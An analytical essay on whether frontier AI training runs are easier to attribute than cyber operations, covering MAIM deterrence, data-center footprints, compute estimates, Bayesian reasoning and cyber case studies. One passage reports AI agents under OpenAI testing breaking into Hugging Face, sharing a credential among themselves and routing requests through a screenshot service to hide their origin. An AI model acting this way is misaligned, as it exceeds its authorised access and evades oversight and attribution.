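# Are frontier AI training runs far easier to attribute than cyber operations?

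## What it means to attribute a training run or a cyber operation

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a project, a release or an attack, with enough confidence to act on the answer. Governments and security companies have attributed computer intrusions for decades. The work is considered difficult because a few people with rented servers can break into a network on another continent. Writers on AI policy now also need to attribute training runs, the computations that produce AI models from data. The largest runs need data centers that draw as much electricity as a city, and many of these writers conclude that a dangerous AI project would be far easier to trace to its owner than a hack.

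*AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a Help Net Security account of work at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, contains both halves of the claim. Data centers for frontier AI (the most capable current models) occupy fixed sites with known addresses, while a cyber intrusion into them leaves less evidence of who acted.

The difference matters because a state can deter or punish only a party it can identify. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that almost any response to an offense, whether by police, diplomats or armed forces, requires identifying the offender first. The same is true of AI policy proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), under which states would deter rivals' bids for AI dominance by threatening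 to sabotage them. A state that sabotaged the wrong data center would antagonize an uninvolved party and leave the dangerous project running.

### Five separate questions

The word "attribution" runs together at least five questions:

- Does the activity exist?
- Where is it?
- Who owns the equipment?
- Who is using the equipment, and on whose orders?
- What is it for?

Detection establishes only that a project or attack exists, whoever is behind it. How an outsider answers the other questions depends a great deal on whether they have detected a building or a network intrusion.

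An outsider who finds the buildings of Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, learns both that it exists and where it is. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes estimates of the world's large AI data centers, lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as the users. An outsider who knows the site and its owner therefore still does not know which of these companies is using a given rack of chips at a given time, or whether the rack is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

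Colossus 2 is an easy case, but locating a data center does not always reveal who owns the chips inside. An entry for October 30 in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to its dataset, moves the chips at a site called VNET Bayin Ulanqab from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)". The analysts had located the site but were still guessing who owned the chips. For most frontier AI chips, the public data identifies an owner but not a location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, draws on Epoch AI's counts of about 20.2 million such chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Its facility search covered only large sites, so a wider search would presumably close part of the gap.

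Investigators of an intrusion tend to learn the attacker's location late. Rid and Buchanan retell a case that the security company CrowdStrike published in June 2014 under the name Putter Panda. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the company, started from a series of coordinated breaches and an online handle, "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of buildings, equipment and military hats. From these Hartley worked out coordinates in Shanghai, which led to the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army.

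Knowing who owns the equipment is very useful with a data center, but it can mislead investigators of a cyber operation, because an attacker may hijack a stranger's computer without the stranger noticing. A rented server is somewhat more helpful, since the provider keeps registration records and logs. Machines that the attackers own and maintain may reveal the attackers' location.

Analysts sometimes group similar intrusions under an invented label such as "Sandworm", which helps them search for patterns without naming who is responsible. Lee, in *The Problems with Seeking and Avoiding True Attribution to Cyber Attacks*, uses "true attribution" only for identifying the person, organization or state behind the activity. A label is useful to a network's defenders, but a government that has only a label does not know whom to threaten.

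Identifying the operator does not establish who gave the orders. *Honing Cyber Attribution* concerns states that obscure their part in an intrusion by delegating the work to non-state agents. A government could presumably obscure its part in a training run in a similar way, by having a private company rent the data center capacity. A satellite photograph of the data center would look the same either way.

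The two cases differ most in purpose. An intrusion is normally already an offense when the victim finds it, and its targets often give an early hint of what the intruders wanted. A search for credit card numbers suggests criminals. The code of one espionage operation, which became public in 2014, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". But the purpose can be unclear. A small power cut might be a warning, a botched attempt at something larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. A data center, by contrast, is ordinarily a lawful business. Any threat it poses comes from the computation inside, which is not visible from outside the building.

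For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating AI chips and verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run as two problems with different methods, and judges verifying use to be difficult overall. Measurements from outside are of limited help. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter on a whole facility can pick up the regular rhythm of a training run, but other loads with a similar cycle also set it off. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that observers may therefore miss an important advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and order unnecessary sabotage.

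### Technical, operational and strategic attribution

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical attribution covers how an attack happened, including the way in, the code and the servers that issued instructions. Operational attribution covers the attack's overall architecture and the attacker's profile. At this level, analysts combine the forensic evidence with other intelligence and the political context. Strategic attribution covers who is responsible, why they did it, and what response is appropriate. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic. Analysts may be able to establish from a log file, beyond much doubt, how an intruder got in, but a motive is a hypothesis they have to test against others.

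The scheme carries over to AI fairly well. How much power a site draws and how many chips it holds are technical questions. What kind of work the chips do is an operational question. Whose program the work belongs to and what that program is meant to achieve are strategic questions. The physical size of a frontier project makes the technical questions easier to answer. But the project is easier to *attribute* only if this advantage extends through to the strategic level, and size does not guarantee that.

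There is reason to expect training runs to be somewhat easier to attribute than cyber operations. Rid and Buchanan contrast cyber operations with ordinary military operations, in which soldiers wear uniforms and many weapons carry markings. If jets bomb a facility in Syria, observers can identify the air force from the aircraft type, the flight path and the geography without identifying any of the pilots. Cyber investigators may have to find an individual before they can find the organization, as Hartley did. A data center is more like the jets. It stands on somebody's territory, somebody supplies its electricity, and an outsider can often name the responsible organization without knowing any of the engineers.

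The contrast between physical and digital evidence is not clean, because a state with good intelligence agencies can also observe the buildings hackers work in. When American investigators worked on Moonlight Maze, a large espionage campaign that came to light in 1998, they used intercepted signals, human sources and past overhead imagery as well as digital traces. They checked the imagery of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. These wider sources let them attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

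### Training runs and their scale

A training run sets a model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it behaves. A fine-tune is further training of an existing model, usually with a tiny share of the original computation. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and fine-tune it on their own machines. A group can therefore fine-tune an open-weight model without ever having owned a data center like the one where it was first trained.

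A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second measures speed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because an international agreement could set its limit in either unit, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Analysts usually measure hardware against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. They convert other chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing capacity.

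The length of a run follows from these quantities:

*training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)*

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data, for one another and for repairs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization and wants a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cluster performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth as much.

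Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or a kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 MW for the hardware in the example. Epoch AI adds 20 to 50% for cooling and other overhead, so the whole site would draw about 130 MW. Such a cluster is no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024.

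The largest sites have since grown far beyond the 100 MW of hardware in the example. In September 2026, Colossus 2 led with about 946 MW of IT power, which includes the computing hardware but not the cooling. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW. By the end of that month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The order at the top is uncertain, since only about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the example's 100 MW is about a twelfth of the current leader's IT power, a gap much too wide for measurement error to explain.

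The formula also shows what a developer would give up by operating on a smaller, less conspicuous scale. The table keeps the speed and utilization fixed and changes the other variables.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,475,000 (all of Colossus 2) | about 10 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 | about 145 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10,000 | about 4 years |
| 10²⁴ | 16 | about 5 years |
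| 10²² | 16 | about 18 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites might begin to miss a facility with fewer than about 10,000 chips. A developer who stayed at that size would need four years for the run in the example, and the rest of the field would have moved on by then. This is the best quantitative reason to think that frontier training is hard to hide, but it has two weaknesses. The computation needed for a given capability may fall over time, as Koopmanschap and Barten stress, and the formula doesn't require the chips to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart worry about clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each that carry out one large run together.

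The two rows with 16 chips come from the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and forbid groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner who stayed within the 16-chip limit could not reach 10²⁴ FLOP in any useful time, but could pass 10²² in under three weeks, on equipment with almost no physical footprint.

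### Three meanings of "easier"

One project can be easier to attribute than another because investigators can find out faster who is responsible, because they can be more certain, or because a government can prove it in public. Training runs might be far easier to attribute than cyber operations in only some of these senses.

Observers can identify a large data center before it is finished, whereas investigators usually begin on an intrusion after it has happened. Epoch AI's list already includes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that it expects to be complete in 2028. Analysts discovered Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, in July 2010, and then found that early versions dated back to November 2005. But watching construction gives early warning only of the building, not of the training run. A run that used all of Colossus 2 could finish in ten days, and a rival who had watched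 the site go up for two years might learn of the run only after it had ended.

Rid and Buchanan argue that the quality of attribution depends on the investigators' resources, the time available and the adversary's sophistication. The claim that training runs are far easier to attribute than cyber operations seems intuitive largely because it compares a data center that nobody is trying to hide with an intrusion whose operators are trying very hard to hide it. A fair comparison would include active concealment (a deliberate effort by the owner to keep a project from being found) on the AI side as well.

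Attributing an operation is also different from proving the attribution publicly. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* argues that, contrary to conventional wisdom, a lot of the significant cyber activity has been attributed, and asks when states should announce what they know. States do not always make their attributions explicit. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defense secretary, described the Shamoon attack on the Saudi state oil company in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without offering evidence that linked them. The press drew the connection. Nineteen months later the Department of Justice indicted five Chinese officers by name and listed their victims in detail, but it still published little forensic evidence.

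A government could publish evidence of a large data center more easily than evidence of a cyber operation, because commercial satellite images and building permits don't expose spies. Evidence of what the chips were computing would more likely come from an informant or an intercepted message, and the government could lose that source by publishing the evidence, as it can in a cyber case.

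## The theoretical argument from physical footprint and its critics

People who think frontier AI projects are easy to attribute usually start from the physical footprint, meaning the buildings, power, cooling, chips and staff that a project needs and outsiders can observe.

1. A frontier AI system needs a very large amount of computation, concentrated in one place or a few.
2. Concentrated computation needs inputs that outsiders can observe.
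3. Only a few governments and companies can supply those inputs.
4. An outsider who has observed a frontier project therefore has only a few possible owners to choose from.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground.

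Visible inputs help outsiders find a project, while having few possible owners helps them attribute it. If developers could hide their data centers perfectly but still needed billions of dollars' worth of chips, an informant's report of a secret project would still leave investigators with only a few suspects. But if data centers stayed visible and thousands of groups could afford one, outsiders would see many projects without knowing who owned them.

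Different evidence bears on each premise. Experiments with distributed training (one run spread over sites joined by ordinary network links) and simulations of hidden projects test whether computation has to be concentrated. Satellite images, building permits and power lines indicate whether outsiders can observe the inputs. Chip sales, financing and hiring show how many actors can supply them. Fine-tunes and other small derivatives of open-weight models indicate whether a dangerous capability needs a frontier-sized run. If it doesn't, the number of possible owners could be very large.

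### Why a short list of suspects matters

Bayes' rule describes how investigators should revise their suspicions when they find new evidence. In terms of odds:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds compare the chance that a suspect is responsible with the chance that someone else is, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect is responsible than if someone else is. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which take the evidence into account.

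In an example with invented numbers, investigators find an unmarked data center that any of 20 companies and governments could own, and they consider all 20 equally likely. They then learn that the building contractor has worked mostly for company A. They judge that history to be 50 times more likely if A is the owner than if any one of the others is. The prior odds on A are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%.

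Suppose instead that 10,000 groups could have been responsible, as might be true of an intrusion that needed only skill and rented servers. The prior odds on any one of them are 1 to 9,999. Evidence of the same strength raises those odds to 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%. To reach 72%, the investigators would need evidence about 26,000 times more likely if the suspected group were responsible than if it were not.

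Each additional piece of evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the others. The table shows the probability that the suspect is responsible after one, two and three pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 50.

| Possible culprits | No evidence | One piece | Two pieces | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 72% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 20% | 93% |

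Investigators with a long list of suspects can still reach a confident answer, but they need more evidence. Independent evidence may also be harder to find in a cyber case, because an intruder who plants one false clue will probably plant others that agree with it. However, the comparison somewhat overstates how much easier data centers are to attribute, because real cyber investigators seldom face 10,000 equally plausible suspects. The choice of target rules most of them out.

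A short list also has to be complete. Suppose the investigators allow a 5% chance that somebody missing from their list is using company A as a front, and divide the remaining 95% equally among the 20 listed companies. The contractor's history fits equally well whether A is the real owner or a front, so the probability that A is the real owner drops from 72% to about 41%. This is a realistic worry because companies in this industry routinely use each other's data centers.

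Karl Mueller applies similar reasoning to air strikes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He considers it safe to presume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, partly because of American sensors and partly because very few states could mount the operation. He is much less confident about smaller covert attacks.

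### What MAIM assumes about seeing rival projects

MAIM depends heavily on rivals being able to see each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would allow a rival alone to develop superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state whose threats failed would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and eventually to wider hostilities. The clearest red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human help.

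A rival can use the physical footprint to work out where such a project might be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point to computing power, chips, data centers and the professional activities of a developer's scientists. They expect rivals to learn what is happening inside through espionage, which they think will be relatively easy. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. For the proposal to work, observers must also be able to tell, early enough to act, whether a data center houses a destabilizing project or merely runs a consumer service. The proposal's supporters hope that inspections and other verification measures will eventually supplement the spying.

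These conditions leave a fairly narrow range of workable security levels. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that discusses a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime, notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI systems away from non-state actors but weak enough for governments to see and sabotage each other's progress.

MAIM's supporters do not claim that AI will always need so much concentrated computation. One of them, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critical article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argued that states can watch and cripple rival projects when those projects require a vast centralization of computing. The supporter added that if future AI required less, states that valued their mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their computing anyway. Such an agreement would be much harder to achieve than centralization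 that arises by itself, and each side would have to check that the other had no chips elsewhere.

### What the critics doubt

Jason Ross Arnold's article for AI Frontiers raises four problems with observing a rival's progress: unreliable proxies, speed, decentralization and the risks of espionage.

Arnold worries that chips, computing power and data centers may be poor proxies for progress, because better algorithms, model designs or methods of learning from data can advance AI without a larger data center. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after using much less infrastructure than American frontier models required. It surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s could perform R1's estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 116 days. This seriously challenges the premise that advanced AI needs concentrated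 computation, because far more organizations can obtain 1,000 such chips than 100,000. Officials failed to anticipate R1, but they did not have to work out who made it, because DeepSeek released it under its own name.

Observers can make the opposite mistake too. Arnold imagines American analysts who correctly identify China as the country stockpiling advanced chips but misread its purpose. They conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

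Progress may also come in bursts too fast for observers to follow. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to a similar objection from David Abecassis that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so this disagreement is about forecasts. The disagreement matters less for identifying who owns a large data center than for identifying its purpose, because outsiders can often name the owner before any training starts.

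Decentralization makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, with more in allied European countries, and some have numerous worksites. Intelligence services would struggle to cover them all. Still, a dozen labs and a few foreign competitors make a list about as long as the one in the 20-suspect example, where a single good piece of evidence helped greatly with attribution.

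Wildeford and Delaney raise a more damaging possibility: distributed computing or underground data centers could let a developer work in relative secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja's remark about size and heat is only a partial answer, because it is meant to show that data centers are vulnerable to attack and has little bearing on a run spread over many small sites. They argue more persuasively that a developer trying to protect itself against every form of sabotage would spend a great deal of time and effort and fall behind its competitors.

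A threat of sabotage would still give developers a reason to hide their projects. Mueller lists concealment and deception among the possible defenses against attacks on AI projects. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects MAIM and recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to attack, partly by hiding and dispersing its infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If governments took this advice, future projects might have a much less revealing footprint than today's projects, which their owners have had little reason to conceal. MAIM's supporters see this danger and ask states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation.

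Espionage can fill some of the gaps that the physical footprint leaves, but Arnold warns that spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and that the rival may feed them false information to look less advanced than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and will do so with or without MAIM. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the agencies' findings accurate. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

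Hendrycks and Khoja also reply more generally to complaints about observability. They argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least offers ways to reduce the danger. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM against doing nothing, but a weak defense of the claim that rivals can see each other's projects, because Hendrycks and Khoja accept that visibility may be poor.

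### Red lines that outsiders can monitor

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it published the essay in a series in which, as MIRI notes, authors speak only for themselves. The conditions are:

- Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
- The deterring state can monitor the red line.
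- It can communicate the red line clearly.
- It has a credible ability to carry out its threat.
- It has a credible will to do so.
- The threatened cost exceeds what the other side stands to gain.
- The other side responds to costs and benefits.

The essay identifies the red line as MAIM's weakest point. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model can do, and a foreign government has to judge it from a distance. A red line at fully automated AI research also comes very late, because the same systems might have been doing acceptable software development shortly before.

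Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would give states enough leverage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect one. The state could threaten other assets instead, but the essay says this appears to be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

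The essay's preferred solution is to draw the red line earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centers. An observer could then detect a violation almost entirely from its physical footprint, without knowing what the chips were computing. But an earlier red line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines might be necessary, and think that MAIM's transparency measures could help states commit to them.

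Inspections would be hard to negotiate in any case. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear facilities are fairly isolated, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about a country's other military capabilities. Civilian and military AI look nearly the same and are used throughout the economy, so an inspector with enough access to tell them apart would also see many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless assume that breakthroughs will be relatively visible, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicize them. If so, outsiders would often know who had developed an AI system without knowing its military uses.

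In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reviews the debate and assigns rough probabilities to three claims, each conditional on the ones before it. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is about 25%.

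Observability mainly affects the 70% figure. Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, because their security is probably too weak to prevent it. But he adds that many influential people in China appear skeptical that today's language models will scale to superintelligence, so China might see the project and misjudge it. The calculation includes no doubt about whose project it is, because Delaney assumes from the start that it is American. The MIRI essay similarly treats the American and Chinese governments as the two parties. With only two possible developers, finding the building is nearly enough to identify the responsible state. A project run on rented chips in a third country would be harder to attribute.

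### Attributing the project or attributing the sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney list "difficult attribution" as one way MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They mean that a state might not know who had attacked it with AI. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, and an autonomous swarm might have no clear operator. They discuss the visibility of AI projects separately, so this point is not about whether states could tell who owned a project.

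Hendrycks and Khoja take the objection to be about sabotage. They reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter a developer even if no one can identify the saboteur. Neither side discusses who owns the data centers.

The table shows what each author doubts about seeing AI projects, and what each means by attribution.

| Source | Difficulty in observing projects | Subject of any remarks on attribution |
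|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers (Arnold) | Judging progress and purpose in time | None |
| Wildeford and Delaney | Hidden or distributed sites; judging a system's capabilities | Attacks carried out with AI |
| MIRI | Detecting that a rival has crossed a red line | None |
| Delaney | Whether China would notice and understand American progress | Sabotage |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Poor visibility, which they consider a problem for any race | Sabotage |
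| Kreps and colleagues (Mueller's chapter) | Following the rate of progress | Attacks on AI facilities |

None of these authors argues that outsiders would struggle to name the owner of a large data center. Their silence is only weak evidence that the task is easy, because several of them assume a contest between two known rivals, so the question of who owns the data center never comes up.

### When the sabotage is a cyber operation

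Hendrycks and Khoja are right that some deterrence works even if the sabotage is never attributed. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leaves the actor worse off even if the action succeeds. A company that expects somebody to wreck its training run has reason not to spend billions of dollars on it, even if it does not know who would do it.

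But this covers only half of the problem, because the state making the threat still has to attribute the project. It could destroy a data center knowing only the address, but to deter the owner beforehand, it has to know whom to warn. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the case for MAIM, also depends on attribution. It urges the United States to make clear that destabilizing AI projects "will provoke retaliation" and to expand its cyberattack capabilities. To retaliate for a project, the United States would need to know who was behind it.

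Attributing sabotage matters once states use it to send messages. Hendrycks and Khoja want a worried state to start with limited interventions that convey its discomfort and its willingness to go further. The developer can understand the message only if it realizes it has been attacked and knows by whom. Neither is certain with a cyber operation. According to the MIRI essay, developers would probably notice interference with a training run fairly often, though perhaps not immediately, because they track a model's performance closely. They could then return to a version saved before the damage. A developer that mistook the attack for a hardware fault would make repairs and carry on without learning about the other state's red lines. If it blamed the wrong country, its government might retaliate against that country.

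Under a MAIM regime that relies on cyber sabotage, the threatening state therefore has to attribute the project, and the developer's government has to attribute the sabotage. The size of a data center makes only the project easier to attribute.

The government investigating the sabotage would have one advantage over investigators of an ordinary hack, since few states would have both the motive and the ability to sabotage a superintelligence project. Suppose, again for illustration, that there were five equally likely suspects. Evidence against one of them with a likelihood ratio of 50 would make the probability that it was responsible about 93%. But a skilled saboteur would try to look like one of the other four. If forged clues cut the ratio to 3, the probability would be about 43%. For this kind of attack, the quality of the evidence may matter more than the number of suspects.

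The list of possible attackers might also be longer than it looks. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. He also suggests a state could covertly hire American criminals to cut a data center's fiber-optic cables or damage its grid connection. Mueller mentions that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals.

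Poor attribution has a mixed effect on MAIM. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But a state that could sabotage a project anonymously would have less reason to fear retaliation, which makes its threat of sabotage more believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That possibility would restrain China only if China expected the United States to identify it as the attacker.

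A saboteur that wanted its message to get through could privately claim responsibility and supply details that only the attacker would know, but it would then lose the protection of anonymity. It could also use missiles, which would leave little doubt about who attacked but carry a much greater risk of war.

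## How well cyber operations have been attributed

Investigators have publicly named the organizations, and sometimes the individual programmers, behind several of the most damaging cyber operations of the past twelve years. Their attributions came between ten days and more than a year and a half after the attacks began, and the most detailed evidence often followed years later. Investigators have done much worse with smaller incidents. Whether training runs are "far easier" to attribute therefore depends a good deal on which cyber operations they are compared with.

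### Why intrusions are hard to trace

A victim's logs record the machine that connected to its network, but the attacker chooses that machine. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes how Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company, used a front company in Britain to lease internet addresses to cybercriminals. An investigator who looked up one of those addresses might have found only a British business. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, and later sanctions targeted a second British front company.

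Attackers can also work through strangers' accounts and machines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes one method in which an agent obtained a credential for Hugging Face's systems and shared it with other agents. One of them used a public web-testing service to build a very long web address that contained a web page with a small program in it, then gave this address to a public screenshot service. The screenshot service's browser opened the page and ran the program, which used the credential to request data from Hugging Face. The data appeared on the page, and the agent read it from the screenshot. Hugging Face's logs would presumably have shown a request from the screenshot company, which did not know its service was being used this way.

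Attribution is also harder when groups share tools. If only one group has a particular piece of malware, finding it in a network is strong evidence against that group. Once other groups can buy or copy the malware, the likelihood ratio falls toward 1, and finding it does little to identify who used it. The same is true of software flaws. Rottinger and colleagues discuss two flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that only three groups exploited before the flaws were disclosed. Analysts connect all three groups to the Chinese state. That left few suspects, but one of them, Warlock, presents itself as a gang that uses ransomware, malware that locks victims' files until they pay. Analysts suspect that Chinese state hackers have begun to use ransomware partly to disguise their operations.

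Even when a group admits to an intrusion, it may remain unclear who did what. In September 2025, an attack on the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace disrupted at least seven major European airports. The EU's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the cause was ransomware. A gang called Everest claimed that it had broken in nine days earlier and taken data on 1.5 million passengers, but denied deploying any ransomware. British and EU reporting did not rule out that another intruder was in the network at the same time.

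The hardest step in attributing a cyber operation is often linking the operator to its sponsor. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group, has knocked European websites offline since March 2022 by flooding them with traffic, with the help of volunteers who run its software. It usually claims its attacks, so investigators knew the group's name from the start. In 2022 and 2023 they mostly took its members for patriotic amateurs. In December 2025, almost four years after the attacks began, the United States and a coalition of partners assessed that an organization established on behalf of the Kremlin had set the group up, and that the organization's employees had helped write the software, pay for the servers and choose targets.

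Sometimes a group's relationship to a state is unclear. The same governments linked another group, CARR, to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They said that some CARR members, unhappy with the GRU's funding, left to found a group called Z-Pentest. In April 2025 Z-Pentest broke into the controls of a Norwegian dam and opened a valve for hours. How far the GRU is responsible for what its former clients did is partly a legal and political question that more forensic evidence might not answer.

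### Five cases

The cases in the table differ in what the attackers wanted and who caught them. The Sony Pictures attackers stole the company's data and destroyed thousands of its computers. NotPetya was malware that wiped data while posing as ransomware. In the SolarWinds case, spies hid a back door in updates to software that many government agencies used to manage their networks. GTG-1002 is the label the AI company Anthropic gave to a group that used its models for espionage.

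| Case | Attack | Discovery | Public attribution | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014 | November 2014 | December 19, 2014, by the FBI | Summary of technical similarities in December 2014; criminal complaint on September 6, 2018 |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | At once | February 15, 2018, by Britain and then the United States | No technical evidence in the British statement; indictment on October 19, 2020 |
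| SolarWinds | From September 2019, possibly January 2019 | November 2020 | "Likely" Russian on January 5, 2021; Russia's foreign intelligence service on April 15, 2021 | Technical advisory for network defenders on April 15, 2021 |
| GTG-1002 | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | November 13, 2025, by Anthropic | Anthropic's report in November 2025 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | By July 16, by Hugging Face; July 19, by OpenAI | July 21, 2026, by OpenAI, which made the link on July 20 | Reports by OpenAI and by outside researchers on August 26, 2026 |

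**Sony Pictures.** The FBI blamed North Korea less than a month after the attack became public (Krebs on Security, 2014). It gave three technical reasons in its statement, *Update in Sony Investigation* (U.S. Department of Justice). The malware shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses written into it had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The attackers' tools also resembled those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI withheld the rest of its evidence to protect its sources and methods.

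All three reasons rest on earlier attributions, so anyone who doubted that North Korea was behind the earlier attacks had little reason to accept the new conclusion. Some experts doubted that conclusion. The head of Norse, a cybersecurity company, told CNN that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible, according to Rogers Park Bench's *FBI blames North Korea for Sony cyber* (2014), a blog post collecting the coverage. Norse suspected a small group that included former Sony employees.

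The evidence that the U.S. Department of Justice published almost four years later fits Norse's theory badly, because it links the Sony attack to later attacks on defense contractors, which disgruntled film studio employees would have had little reason to carry out. *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* summarizes a complaint against a programmer called Park Jin Hyok. In 2016 and 2017, emails aimed at American defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin, came from some of the same accounts and aliases as the Sony attack, and somebody had at times opened these accounts from North Korean internet addresses. The malware in those emails contained a distinctive data table that also appeared in the malware used against Sony and several banks.

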